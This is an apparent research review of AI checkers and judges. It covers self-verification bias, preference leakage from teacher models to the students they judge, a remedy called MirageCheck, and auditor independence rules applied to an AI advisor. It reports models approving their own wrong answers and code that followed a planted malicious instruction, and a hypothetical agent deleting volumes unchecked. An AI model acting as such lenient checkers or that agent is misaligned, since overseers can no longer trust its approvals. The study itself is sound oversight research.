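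Lu and colleagues also place some closely related models in different families. They count DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 as separate families, although the DeepSeek models started as Qwen models, and they separate each base model from the version trained further. This may make the advantage of checking models from other families look smaller than it is.

### Six models judge the same mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dealt with unequal mistakes by having every model judge the same ones. They used six small open-weight models that can read images and five question sets about medical images, with questions such as which organ a scan shows or which side an abnormality is on.

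At first, each model judged only its own answers, in a fresh conversation. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers, and nearly half of all their verdicts were wrong. Medical images seem especially hard. In a smaller comparison, the rate of approving wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for everyday images.

Then all six models judged every wrong answer from all six, without being told who had written it. This produced 122,364 verdicts. To find out whether a model was especially likely to approve its own mistakes, Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that can be written in simplified form as

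$$\log\frac{P(\text{approve})}{1-P(\text{approve})} = v_j + g_i + d + s_j\,\mathbf{1}\{i=j\}$$

The term v<sub>j</sub> measures how lenient checker j is with all writers, g<sub>i</sub> measures how convincing writer i's mistakes are to all checkers, and d is the effect of the collection. The full version also allows for differences between individual questions. After accounting for these effects, s<sub>j</sub> measures the extra leniency when checker and writer are the same model.

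All six models showed this extra leniency. A model's odds of approving a wrong answer were between 2.32 times (Lingshu) and 8.53 times (MedGemma) as high when it had written the answer itself. At those ratios, a checker that approves 60% of other models' wrong answers would approve 78% or 93% of its own. In a smaller sample, Jin and colleagues found an average effect of about 18 percentage points.

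The analysis has no separate category for related models. For example, it treats Gemma and MedGemma as unrelated, though both come from Google. The result is therefore strong evidence about identical models but provides little evidence about models from the same family.

### Why would a model approve its own mistake?

General leniency explains much of the 71.0%. When Jin and colleagues showed one of the models, Phi-4, two different answers to the same question, it approved both in 73% of cases. When the answers were yes and no, it approved both in 93%. But general leniency can't explain why models were more lenient towards their own answers, because v<sub>j</sub> already accounts for it.

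Leniency also affects much newer models. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 approved 28 faulty code changes at its high effort setting, even though it described the fault in 16 of those reviews. It may have approved those 16 because it treated the missing behaviour as outside the task's requirements. A server company with such an advisor should read its comments as well as its verdicts.

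Another possibility is that strong models make subtler mistakes, which any checker would miss. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o-mini checked answers to school mathematics problems from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It approved 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The checker and the Qwen models come from different companies, so kinship can't explain the increase. Subtler mistakes can also make a model appear to favour its own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at rejecting wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems when it had written them, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Jin and colleagues allow for this with g<sub>i</sub>, but Lu and colleagues have no equivalent control.

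A model may also prefer text that reads like its own. To test this, Jin and colleagues took equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Models favoured their own answers in both groups, by about 10 points when the answers were right and 18 when they were wrong. Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for one's own answers can't fully explain the effect. The evidence for this is weaker than the average suggests. The extra preference for wrong answers was large for Gemma, smaller for two other models, and close to zero or reversed for the remaining three. Part of it may arise because models already approve most right answers, which leaves less room to favour their own. Measured as odds, the extra preference wasn't statistically significant for any single model.

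The explanation that matters most for inherited errors is a shared blind spot, where the checker would make the same mistake if it solved the problem. Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answers and had each model solve the questions again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. By a stricter count, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. These mistakes were stable, so a model that checks by solving the problem again would approve most of them. The test doesn't prove that the models reached their original verdicts this way.

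Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models also gain so little from checking themselves because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the solvers' written reasoning for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Qwen3 used them in 96% of its solutions and DeepSeek in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which did gain something from self-checking. The comparison is suggestive, but the newer models differ in many other ways, and nobody stopped them from checking while solving to see whether a later check would then help more. If Lu and colleagues are right, most of the mistakes an advisor sees from an agent that has learned to check its work will already have survived a similar check.

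### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues also built a remedy that uses the same model throughout. MirageCheck re-examines only the answers the model has approved:

1. **Find a rival.** In a fresh conversation, the model answers the question again without seeing the first answer.
2. **Contrast.** The model compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them.
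3. **Measure.** A fresh copy sees only the image and that question, and writes down what it observes.
4. **Bind.** Another copy receives the observation and both answers, in random order and without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

If it picks the original answer, the approval stands. Otherwise MirageCheck withdraws it.

The rival answer only determines what to look for, and the model has to record what it sees before either answer can influence it. Showing the answers during the third step raised false acceptance by about 3 points.

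Averaged over the six models, plain checking approved 71.0% of wrong answers, the best competing method 59.4%, and MirageCheck 44.8%. The paper reports the difference between the last two as a 14.6-point reduction. Its breakdown by collection shows a 19.4-point reduction, from 58.9% to 39.5%, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. MirageCheck also rejected more right answers. On one collection, the share it rejected rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. If right and wrong answers count equally, its verdicts were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

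MirageCheck is slow, averaging about nine calls to the model per answer. In a test on two collections, it approved 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote of nine plain checks approved 76%, so the extra calls alone don't explain the improvement.

The relevance of evidence seems to matter more than the amount. In another experiment, models judged whether something was in the left or right half of an image, or the top or bottom half. They were correct 48% of the time without help, 57% when told the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when told an accurate but irrelevant coordinate.

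Repeated checking without such evidence can lower accuracy. Jin and colleagues ran a loop in which a model answered, checked its answer, and answered again after seeing the verdict. After five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the collection, were still wrong and had the checker's approval. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck in the loop, it ended at 41.3%, so the method prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting accuracy.

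The server company could try something similar by having a fresh copy of the large model answer the distinguishing question from the volume's logs alone. The first step is the weak point, because the large model will probably call the volume a leftover again. The company could get around this by always supplying "backup" as the rival.

### When the answer is an action

An extra problem with agents is that they often judge a command in the same conversation in which they wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on code changes and on tasks such as handling email. Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files.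 Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

When the model rated its code in a fresh conversation, a working change outscored a broken one 99% of the time, compared with 89% when it did so in the same turn. As with the bias that Tsui found, a separate conversation should avoid most of this problem, unless the company's software presents the agent's earlier work as the advisor's own. The medical models showed self-favouring even in fresh conversations, so this precaution doesn't remove every form of it.

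Agents that can run tests gain from checking themselves. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents checked almost every solution and detected 61% of the wrong ones, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were right. We can estimate from these averages that roughly 31% of all solutions were right, so the verifier gain was about 20 points. That is much more than the near-zero gains of the strongest models in Lu and colleagues' study, probably because a failed test is new evidence and not just a second opinion.

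The source of the evidence can matter more than the choice of checker. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, simulated agents that restart jobs, change access rights or delete files, often on the basis of outdated information. Two checks had to approve each action. The first always read data from the same source as the agent. The table shows how many unsafe actions got through with different second checks:

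| Second check | Same data source | Separate data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Using a different model reduced the figure by 11 points, and using a separate source reduced it by 41. Zheng and colleagues deliberately put faults into the data, which favours a separate source, and they varied the relation between the two checkers, not between agent and checker. A test on financial documents didn't reproduce the effect. Still, unrelated models can fail together if they read the same bad information. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), misleading wording in a tool's output led checkers to accept false answers in 90 of 90 trials. They accepted none of the same answers when the wording was clear.

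A separate source would help the server agent if the list of volumes were out of date. It would help less with the large model's habit, because the list correctly shows that the volume is unattached and the model draws the wrong conclusion from that.

### Teachers checking their own students

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the most direct test. A teacher with 4 billion weights had trained a student with 1.7 billion through on-policy distillation. The experiment used the teacher in two ways on 85 of the student's wrong solutions, all to mathematics problems that the teacher could solve at least half the time.

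In one test, the teacher had to finish a partly written solution. When it started from scratch, it got 82% right. When it started near the end of the student's work, it got 29% right, and in 35% of attempts it reached the student's own wrong answer. In the other test, the teacher had to list the errors in the student's text. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it listed were real, and this share hardly changed even where the teacher could almost never finish the solution correctly. So a teacher can follow a mistake that it would recognise if asked to look for it. The server company should therefore ask its advisor to find errors in the plan rather than to continue it.

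These figures are weaker evidence about approval than they seem, because they show how many of the teacher's objections were valid but not how many mistakes it missed. Every solution in the test was wrong, so they also don't show how often the teacher would object to a correct one. The test also left out another 65 wrong solutions to problems that the teacher usually failed itself, where inherited errors are most likely.

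A teacher model's scores for each token a student writes can't replace asking the teacher whether the student's answer is right. *DiffGate* (2026) measured how strongly an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher disagreed with each token a smaller Qwen3 student wrote. On mathematics problems, the average disagreement was almost the same for right and wrong solutions, and the largest disagreements were often about ordinary words.

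Rajput and colleagues tested a setup similar to the server company's loop. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on corrections from an OpenAI model and had GPT-4o-mini check its answers. The checker judged about 3% of the answers that reached the user to be wrong, but the true figure was between 14% and 32%, depending on the round of training. The study had only one training run, and no unrelated checker judged the same answers, so the result doesn't show whether the link between teacher and checker made any difference.

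*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* compares teachers for the particle-physics classifiers, although it didn't use them as checkers. When one teacher wrongly accepted a particle spray and another rejected it, the first teacher's students were more likely to accept it too. If the second teacher had checked those students' answers on these sprays, it would have caught the mistake.

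## Do AI judges overrate the students trained on their output?

A student often gets higher scores from the model that trained it than from other judges, even on questions that have no right answer. Most of the evidence comes from judges that compare chatbot answers, but an advisor makes a similar judgement when it decides whether a plan seems reasonable.

### How a judge compares two answers

Developers often use one language model to grade others. The judge reads a question and two answers, usually without knowing who wrote them, and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The order of the answers often changes the verdict, so researchers usually ask twice, swapping the answers the second time. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts switched to a different winner after the swap, and they counted those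 comparisons as ties.

An answer key can reveal when a checker has approved a wrong answer, but many comparisons have no answer key. Suppose two agents each propose a sound plan for fixing a full disk, one as a numbered checklist and the other as a paragraph about the risks. Neither plan is wrong, so the verdict depends on which format the judge rates higher. If the large model rates checklists higher and also writes them, its student will learn to write them too, and will tend to win when the large model is the judge. In such a case, the large model overrates its student if it rates the student higher than people or other judges would.

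### Three teachers that are also judges

Li and colleagues named this effect preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers. They started with versions of the students that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training might have passed on another model's preferences. The students answered the 500 questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0, two collections of open-ended requests, and all three teachers judged their answers.

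Let w<sub>ij</sub> be the win rate of teacher i's student when teacher j is the judge. For each student, take the average of its win rates with the two judges:

$$m_i = \frac{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}{2}, \qquad m_j = \frac{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}{2}$$

The preference leakage score is the average amount by which each student does better than this with its own teacher:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-m_i}{m_i} + \frac{w_{jj}-m_j}{m_j}\right)$$

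On AlpacaEval, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had these win rates:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's student averages 45.95% and Gemini's averages 54.05%. When its own teacher is the judge, each student does 9.15 points better than its average. That is 19.9% of the first average and 16.9% of the second, and the score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the gap between the two judges, which is 18.3 points here. Both judges read the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce this gap.

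The table gives the average over both benchmarks. It includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues added later:

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

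The exact size of the bias is uncertain. When Li and colleagues reworded the judges' instructions, the Arena-Hard bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students rose from 28.7% to 38.7%.

Both judges may be biased even when the score is near zero. If GPT-4o and Llama prefer similar answers, each will rate the other's student as highly as its own, and both may still rate the two students higher than people would. The score also doesn't show how much of the bias comes from each judge. To measure that, Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least.

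### Same model, descendant or relative

So far the judge and the teacher have been the same model. Li and colleagues also tested the looser ties, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, new student gets the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, new student gets different prompts | 22.3% |
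| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance tests, a student of the judge wrote the answers used to train a new student. The judge's preference was almost as strong after this extra step. A company that buys training data from a supplier could therefore end up with an agent that its advisor favours for reasons nobody at the company knows about. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar link among models that read images, where LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its own successors.

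The family results are harder to interpret because the judges from a different series, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker. Less consistent verdicts could have lowered the score even if the models' preferences were the same.

### What the student picks up

Leakage rose steadily with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller students generally showed more leakage. Among Llama students, the score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion weights to 23.4% at 8 billion, but among Qwen2.5 students it peaked at 3 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur in every answer, such as the format.

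The method of training made a larger difference. Leakage was 23.6% with fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 5.2% with direct preference optimisation, in which the student learns from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers. The second figure is surprisingly low, since that student learns directly from its judge's verdicts. One possible explanation is that most of what leaks is the teacher's way of writing, which is hard to learn from its choices between texts it didn't write. Students that only saw four of the teacher's answers, as examples in their instructions, showed no leakage (−2.7%).

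The judges could not reliably recognise their own students. When asked whether their student had written an answer, or which of two answers was their student's, they were right 30% to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But BERT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained to tell the three teachers' students apart, was right 82.4% of the time. The students' answers evidently differed in recognisable ways, and the judges responded to these differences without being able to identify them. Asking an advisor not to judge work it recognises as its own student's would therefore achieve little.

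To find out what the mark consists of, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge, removing the style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. So part of the preference is for surface features, but some of the rest may be for content, such as which risks an answer mentions.

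### Is some of the preference earned?

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the correct answer is known. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers being compared was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it preferred its own. Much of a strong model's self-preference is therefore justified. But when the other answer was the right one, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time.

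Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that a judge may choose badly on such problems whoever wrote the answers, because the problems are too hard for it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the difference:

$$\Delta = s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R)$$

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer in the brackets. The judge's own wrong answer is o<sub>J</sub>, the other model's wrong answer is o<sub>K</sub>, and o<sub>R</sub> is the better answer that each is compared with. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained. Much more remained in some large models. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 54%, 20 percentage points more than for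 other models' wrong answers, though this figure is based on only 20 problems.

This correction matters for explaining the bias, but less for deciding whether to rely on the judge. The judge still accepts its own wrong answers, even if it would accept anyone else's just as often. The control can also hide a shared error if the judge accepts the other model's answer because it would have made the same mistake.

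Differences in answer quality can also distort comparisons between model families. Awuni and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and never let a judge assess its own text. When they measured bias by how much each judge favoured its own family over the others, Qwen, which wrote the best answers, appeared strongly biased (16 points), and Yi, which wrote the worst, appeared unbiased. When they instead compared different judges' ratings of the same family, every family scored higher with its own judge, by 3.4 points for Llama and between 7.6 and 8.4 for the others.

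Familiarity seems to account for much of this advantage. On average, judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. Distillation trains a student to write text its teacher finds probable, so a distilled student should benefit in the same way.

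Judges can also favour models outside their family. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama 51%.

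### Results from newer models

The newer studies test self-preference, but they don't repeat the step of training students on a judge's answers. Their results are mixed.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models. On medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. The Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves. On a test of following instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a list of yes-or-no requirements. Some self-preference remained with the lists, even when a program could check every requirement.

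*RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge pairs of model-written conversations. GPT-5.5 came second on pairs it had written and seventh on pairs written by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus rose from eleventh to third on its own pairs, while the other 19 models stayed in nearly the same order. A model apparently agrees more readily with a standard of quality that it helped to set. By contrast, *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong tendency for frontier judges to grade answers about child safety more leniently when the answers came from their own model family.

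Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models favour their own work when writing style can't play a part. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher. This preference disappeared when Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. Each of those two gave at least 81% of its ratings on two neighbouring scores. The selections contained no text written by the models, so the result fits the idea that familiar text drives much of the bias.

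Labels still affected the ratings, with the same selections averaging about 4.9 when the judge read that they were its own and 4.5 when it read that another language model had made them. Khullar and colleagues had found that such labels made little difference to ratings of code and actions. The results might differ because story elements leave more room for opinion.

### Does this plan seem reasonable?

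The server company could ask its advisor a question with a definite answer, such as whether a volume's files include last night's backup. If it asks whether the agent's plan seems reasonable, the advisor has to weigh caution against speed and decide how much investigation is enough. The agent learned to make these judgments from the advisor. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics questions and more on writing and programming, where several answers can be good. None of these studies measured leakage in decisions to approve an agent's actions.

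A bias about as large as in the AlpacaEval case would weaken the advisor's approval as evidence without making it worthless. Suppose an impartial judge picks the better of two plans 75% of the time. If it picks the agent's plan, the odds that this plan is better are multiplied by 75/25 = 3. Now suppose bias makes the advisor 9 percentage points more likely to pick the agent's plan, which is half the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini. The advisor then picks that plan 84% of the time when it is better and 34% when it is worse, so its approval multiplies the odds by only about 2.5. If the advisor picks the other plan, the odds that the other plan is better are multiplied by 66/16, or about 4, compared with 3 for the impartial judge.

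This calculation assumes that the advisor's preferences are unrelated to safety. But a preference for short, decisive plans may partly explain why the large model never looks inside a volume before deleting it. In that case, the plans that most need an objection would get the largest bonus.

Simple instructions don't seem to help. Li and colleagues tested remedies on comparisons that people had already judged, with GPT-4 judging answers from models trained on its output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model's answer than the other one. The difference was 17.8 points without a remedy, 18.3 after a warning to be impartial, and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. Correcting its verdicts with a bias estimated from similar comparisons reduced the difference to 7.3, but estimating the bias requires human judgements. Adding a related model as a second judge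 may not help much either. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), auditing a Qwen judge with another Qwen model recovered only a fraction of the accuracy it had lost to misleading cues, such as a user's stated preference.

Leakage can bias the choice of agent before the agent ever asks for approval. If the company uses the large model to choose between two candidates, the one trained on that model's examples has an advantage that may have nothing to do with running servers. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, avoided this in a system that ranks children's stories by how well they reflect a culture. One judge supplied the training scores, and a judge from another model family, which had no part in training or choosing settings, did the final evaluation. The distilled student still did well, so it had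 learned more than how to score well with the judge that trained it. The company would have to choose its outside judge carefully, because GPT-4o and Llama barely differed in their judgments of each other's students despite coming from different developers.

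## What do auditor independence rules say about reviewing one's own work?

Accountants have detailed rules to stop auditors from checking their own work. Under the main international test, a model that checks an agent it trained is in the same position as an accounting firm that audits figures it prepared. The rules forbid firms from doing this for their most important clients. The evidence that self-review makes human audits worse is weak, but human auditors have some protections that a model lacks.

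### What an audit is for

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and investors use them to judge the company and its managers. *In the Arena*, from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors in the United States, traces modern accounting to the railroads, the first private businesses to raise so much money from distant investors that the owners and the managers were different people. Most investors can't check the figures themselves, so an auditor, which is an outside accounting firm, examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. Like an advisor's approval, this opinion is useful only if the auditor would have objected to false accounts.

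Managers often want accountants to do more than audit, such as value assets, prepare tax returns or install software. Suppose a firm values a client's patent at $40 million, and the client puts that figure in its accounts. If the same firm audits the accounts, it has to decide whether $40 million is right. If the figure is wrong, the firm might defend it to avoid embarrassment, or it might repeat the same faulty method in good faith and get the same number.

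### The self-review threat

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that professional bodies build into their own rules. ACCA, a large professional body based in Britain, includes the 2025 edition in its rulebook, *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The paragraph numbers below come from the 2025 edition.

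Paragraph 600.14 A1 defines a self-review threat as the danger that a firm "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment" it made while providing another service, when its audit team will rely on that judgment. It also covers earlier work that involved no judgment. The definition doesn't include motive, so it applies equally to an auditor who hides a mistake and one who can't see it.

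Paragraph R600.15 sets out the test. Before providing a service to an audit client, the firm must decide whether there is a risk that both of these things will happen:

- **(a)** The results of the service will form part of the client's accounting records, financial controls or financial statements, or will affect them.
- **(b)** During the audit, the team will evaluate or rely on judgments that the firm made, or work that it did, as part of the service.

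The patent valuation meets both conditions. Interviewing job applicants for the client usually meets neither, and the code treats recruiting as a source of other threats, such as becoming too familiar with the client. A risk that both conditions will hold is enough for the test to apply, even if the firm doesn't expect a mistake.

The test dates from IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021), where it was numbered R600.14. IESBA has since added a paragraph on technology, 600.6, so the later paragraph numbers have increased by one. The new paragraph applies the same rules when a firm uses technology to provide a service, or sells or licenses technology that provides one.

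### Bans, exceptions and safeguards

The code is strictest about public interest entities, which include listed companies, banks and insurers. Paragraph R600.17 forbids a firm to provide any service to such an audit client if the service might create a self-review threat. According to paragraph 600.16 A2, the threat cannot be eliminated for these clients, and no safeguard can reduce it to an acceptable level. The ban applies even if the service would have only a small effect on the accounts.

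The code's stated reason for the ban is that the public expects more independence from the auditors of these companies. The code distinguishes independence of mind, the ability to reach a conclusion without improper influence, from independence in appearance, which depends on what a reasonable and informed outsider would think. Such an outsider can't see whether the firm reviewed its own valuation honestly, so the ban doesn't depend on a finding that firms always fail to catch their own mistakes.

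The one exception, in paragraph R600.18, lets an auditor give a public interest entity advice on matters that arise during the audit, such as how to correct an entry or improve a financial control. Without it, an auditor who found a mistake could hardly tell the client how to fix it. The auditor must not take over management's decisions and must still deal with any other threats to its independence.

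For other clients, a firm may be able to reduce the threat. Paragraph 600.19 A3 gives three examples of safeguards:

- People outside the audit team provide the service.
- A suitable reviewer who took no part in the service checks the audit or the service.
- An appropriate authority, such as a tax office, approves the result in advance.

If no safeguard is good enough, the firm must change the service to remove the problem, give up the service, or give up the audit.

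### The American rules

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, starts from a general standard. An auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it couldn't judge objectively and impartially. In applying this standard, the SEC first considers whether a service or relationship does any of the following:

1. It gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest.
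2. It puts the auditor in the position of auditing its own work.
3. It makes the auditor act as the client's manager or employee.
4. It makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also sold it consulting work, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from providing certain services to the public companies they audit. The SEC's rule lists ten banned services. The first five are bookkeeping, designing or installing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work and internal auditing. A firm may provide these if it can reasonably conclude that its audit won't cover the results, which is close to condition (a) of the IESBA test. The other five are management, recruiting, investment services, legal services and expert testimony on the client's behalf. These have no such exception, because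 their main danger is that the auditor takes the client's side or makes its decisions.

SEC staff are stricter than IESBA about safeguards. Their June 2022 statement, *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence*, warns that safeguards cannot make up for a violation of the independence rule, even where other regulators would accept them. It also warns firms not to treat the list of banned services as a checklist, because an unlisted service can still violate the general standard.

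### Applying the test to the server agent

The large model wrote the worked examples and now reviews the agent's commands. The table compares this with the patent valuation:

| Part of the test | Accounting firm | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier judgment | The patent is worth $40 million | Unattached volumes are leftovers |
| Service | A valuation | Several thousand worked examples |
| (a) The results affect what is under review | The figure goes into the accounts | The habit goes into the agent's weights and then into its commands |
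| (b) The reviewer evaluates or relies on the judgment | The audit team decides whether the figure is right | The advisor decides whether the volume is a leftover |

The large model meets both conditions, although condition (a) applies less directly than it does to the patent. The model trained the agent that wrote the deletion command, which is more like designing a client's accounting software than keeping the client's books. The SEC's list also bars an auditor from designing a system that generates information significant to the client's financial statements.

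Condition (b) clearly holds for an inherited error but not for an imitation slip, where the advisor isn't reviewing a judgment of its own. But a firm has to apply the test before it provides the service, when nobody knows which mistakes the agent will make. Some of them may be inherited, so the risk exists from the start.

The code also requires a firm that provides several services to consider their combined effect. The server company might have the large model write the examples, filter them, choose between two candidate agents and then approve the chosen agent's commands. The model could introduce a habit through the examples and then miss it at each later step.

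The company's next step depends on what it counts as a public interest entity. If its servers hold hospital records, it might adopt the strict rule and never let the teacher act as the advisor. For less important systems, it could follow the code's other options. It could change the service by having people write all the examples that involve deletion, or it could have another model write the examples or review the commands.

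The exception for advice applies fairly well to AI advisors. An advisor that objects to a deletion may suggest listing the volume's files first, much as an auditor may suggest a correction. But if the agent does whatever the advisor suggests, the advisor is effectively managing the servers. If the advisor writes a whole plan and later approves the commands in it, it is reviewing its own work again.

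The safeguards carry over less well. A fresh copy of the large model would satisfy the second safeguard, since that copy took no part in writing the examples, but it would have the same habit. Approval from an outside authority is more promising. For example, the company could require the employee responsible for backups to confirm before the agent deletes any volume.

### What accountants are told about their own AI tools

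Accountancy bodies have begun to apply the self-review threat to AI. The *Statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a consultation draft from CCAB, a group of British and Irish accountancy bodies, gives the example of an accountant who uses an AI system they helped to design or install, without independent oversight. It suggests third-party assessments of AI tools as one safeguard. The conflict in its examples always involves a person or firm with ties to a system, and never two AI systems with a common origin.

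CCAB also used AI to write the draft. Its ethics group gave several AI tools an initial draft and references, combined parts of their output, and checked the result. The group was therefore partly reviewing its own work, but technical specialists from the member bodies also checked the text.

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, also has guidance on AI. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* (2026) explains that this guidance separates three risks: an AI tool may produce a faulty result, a person may misunderstand a correct one, or the firm's method of using the tool may break auditing standards. An inherited error is a risk of the first kind. The regulator holds the firm and the partner in charge fully responsible for the audit whatever tools they use, so a person has to be able to notice the fault. IESBA (2026) published a staff paper on emerging technologies in July and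 plans another on AI.

### Does reviewing one's own work make audits worse?

Research on human auditors gives the bans only limited support. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that restated, or corrected, their published accounts with similar companies that didn't. It used detailed records of the fees the companies paid between 1995 and 2000, before the Sarbanes–Oxley bans.

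| Service from the auditor | Link between higher fees and restatements |
|---|---|
| Designing and installing financial information systems | No significant positive link |
| Internal auditing | No significant positive link |
| Tax services | Significant negative link |
| Unspecified services | Some positive link |

The first two services are on the banned list, and both can require auditors to check their own work. If self-review did a lot of damage, companies that paid higher fees for these services should have restated more often. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services restated less often. Kinney and colleagues consider this consistent with a net benefit from buying tax services from the auditor, and other research has also found benefits from knowing the client. A firm that prepares a company's tax returns learns about its business, which can help in the audit. The significant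 links came mainly from larger companies.

A 2023 review of the research found that these services did no clear harm to the actual quality of audits but lowered their perceived quality. In the code's terms, the services seem to damage independence in appearance more clearly than independence of mind. Investors act on what they believe about an audit, so a loss of trust matters even if the accounts are correct. If nobody outside the server company relies on the advisor's approval, the company has less reason to care about appearances and mainly needs to know how many bad commands get through.

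The restatement results have three weaknesses as evidence for that question. Companies chose which services to buy, so those that bought tax services may have been better run to begin with. A link that isn't statistically significant may still exist. The most serious weakness is that a restatement happens only after someone finds the mistake. If an auditor overlooks its own error and nobody else notices it, the company doesn't restate and the audit looks successful. The server company would have the same problem if it judged its advisor by the number of mistakes that came to light, because a faulty backup wouldn't be counted until someone tried to restore it.

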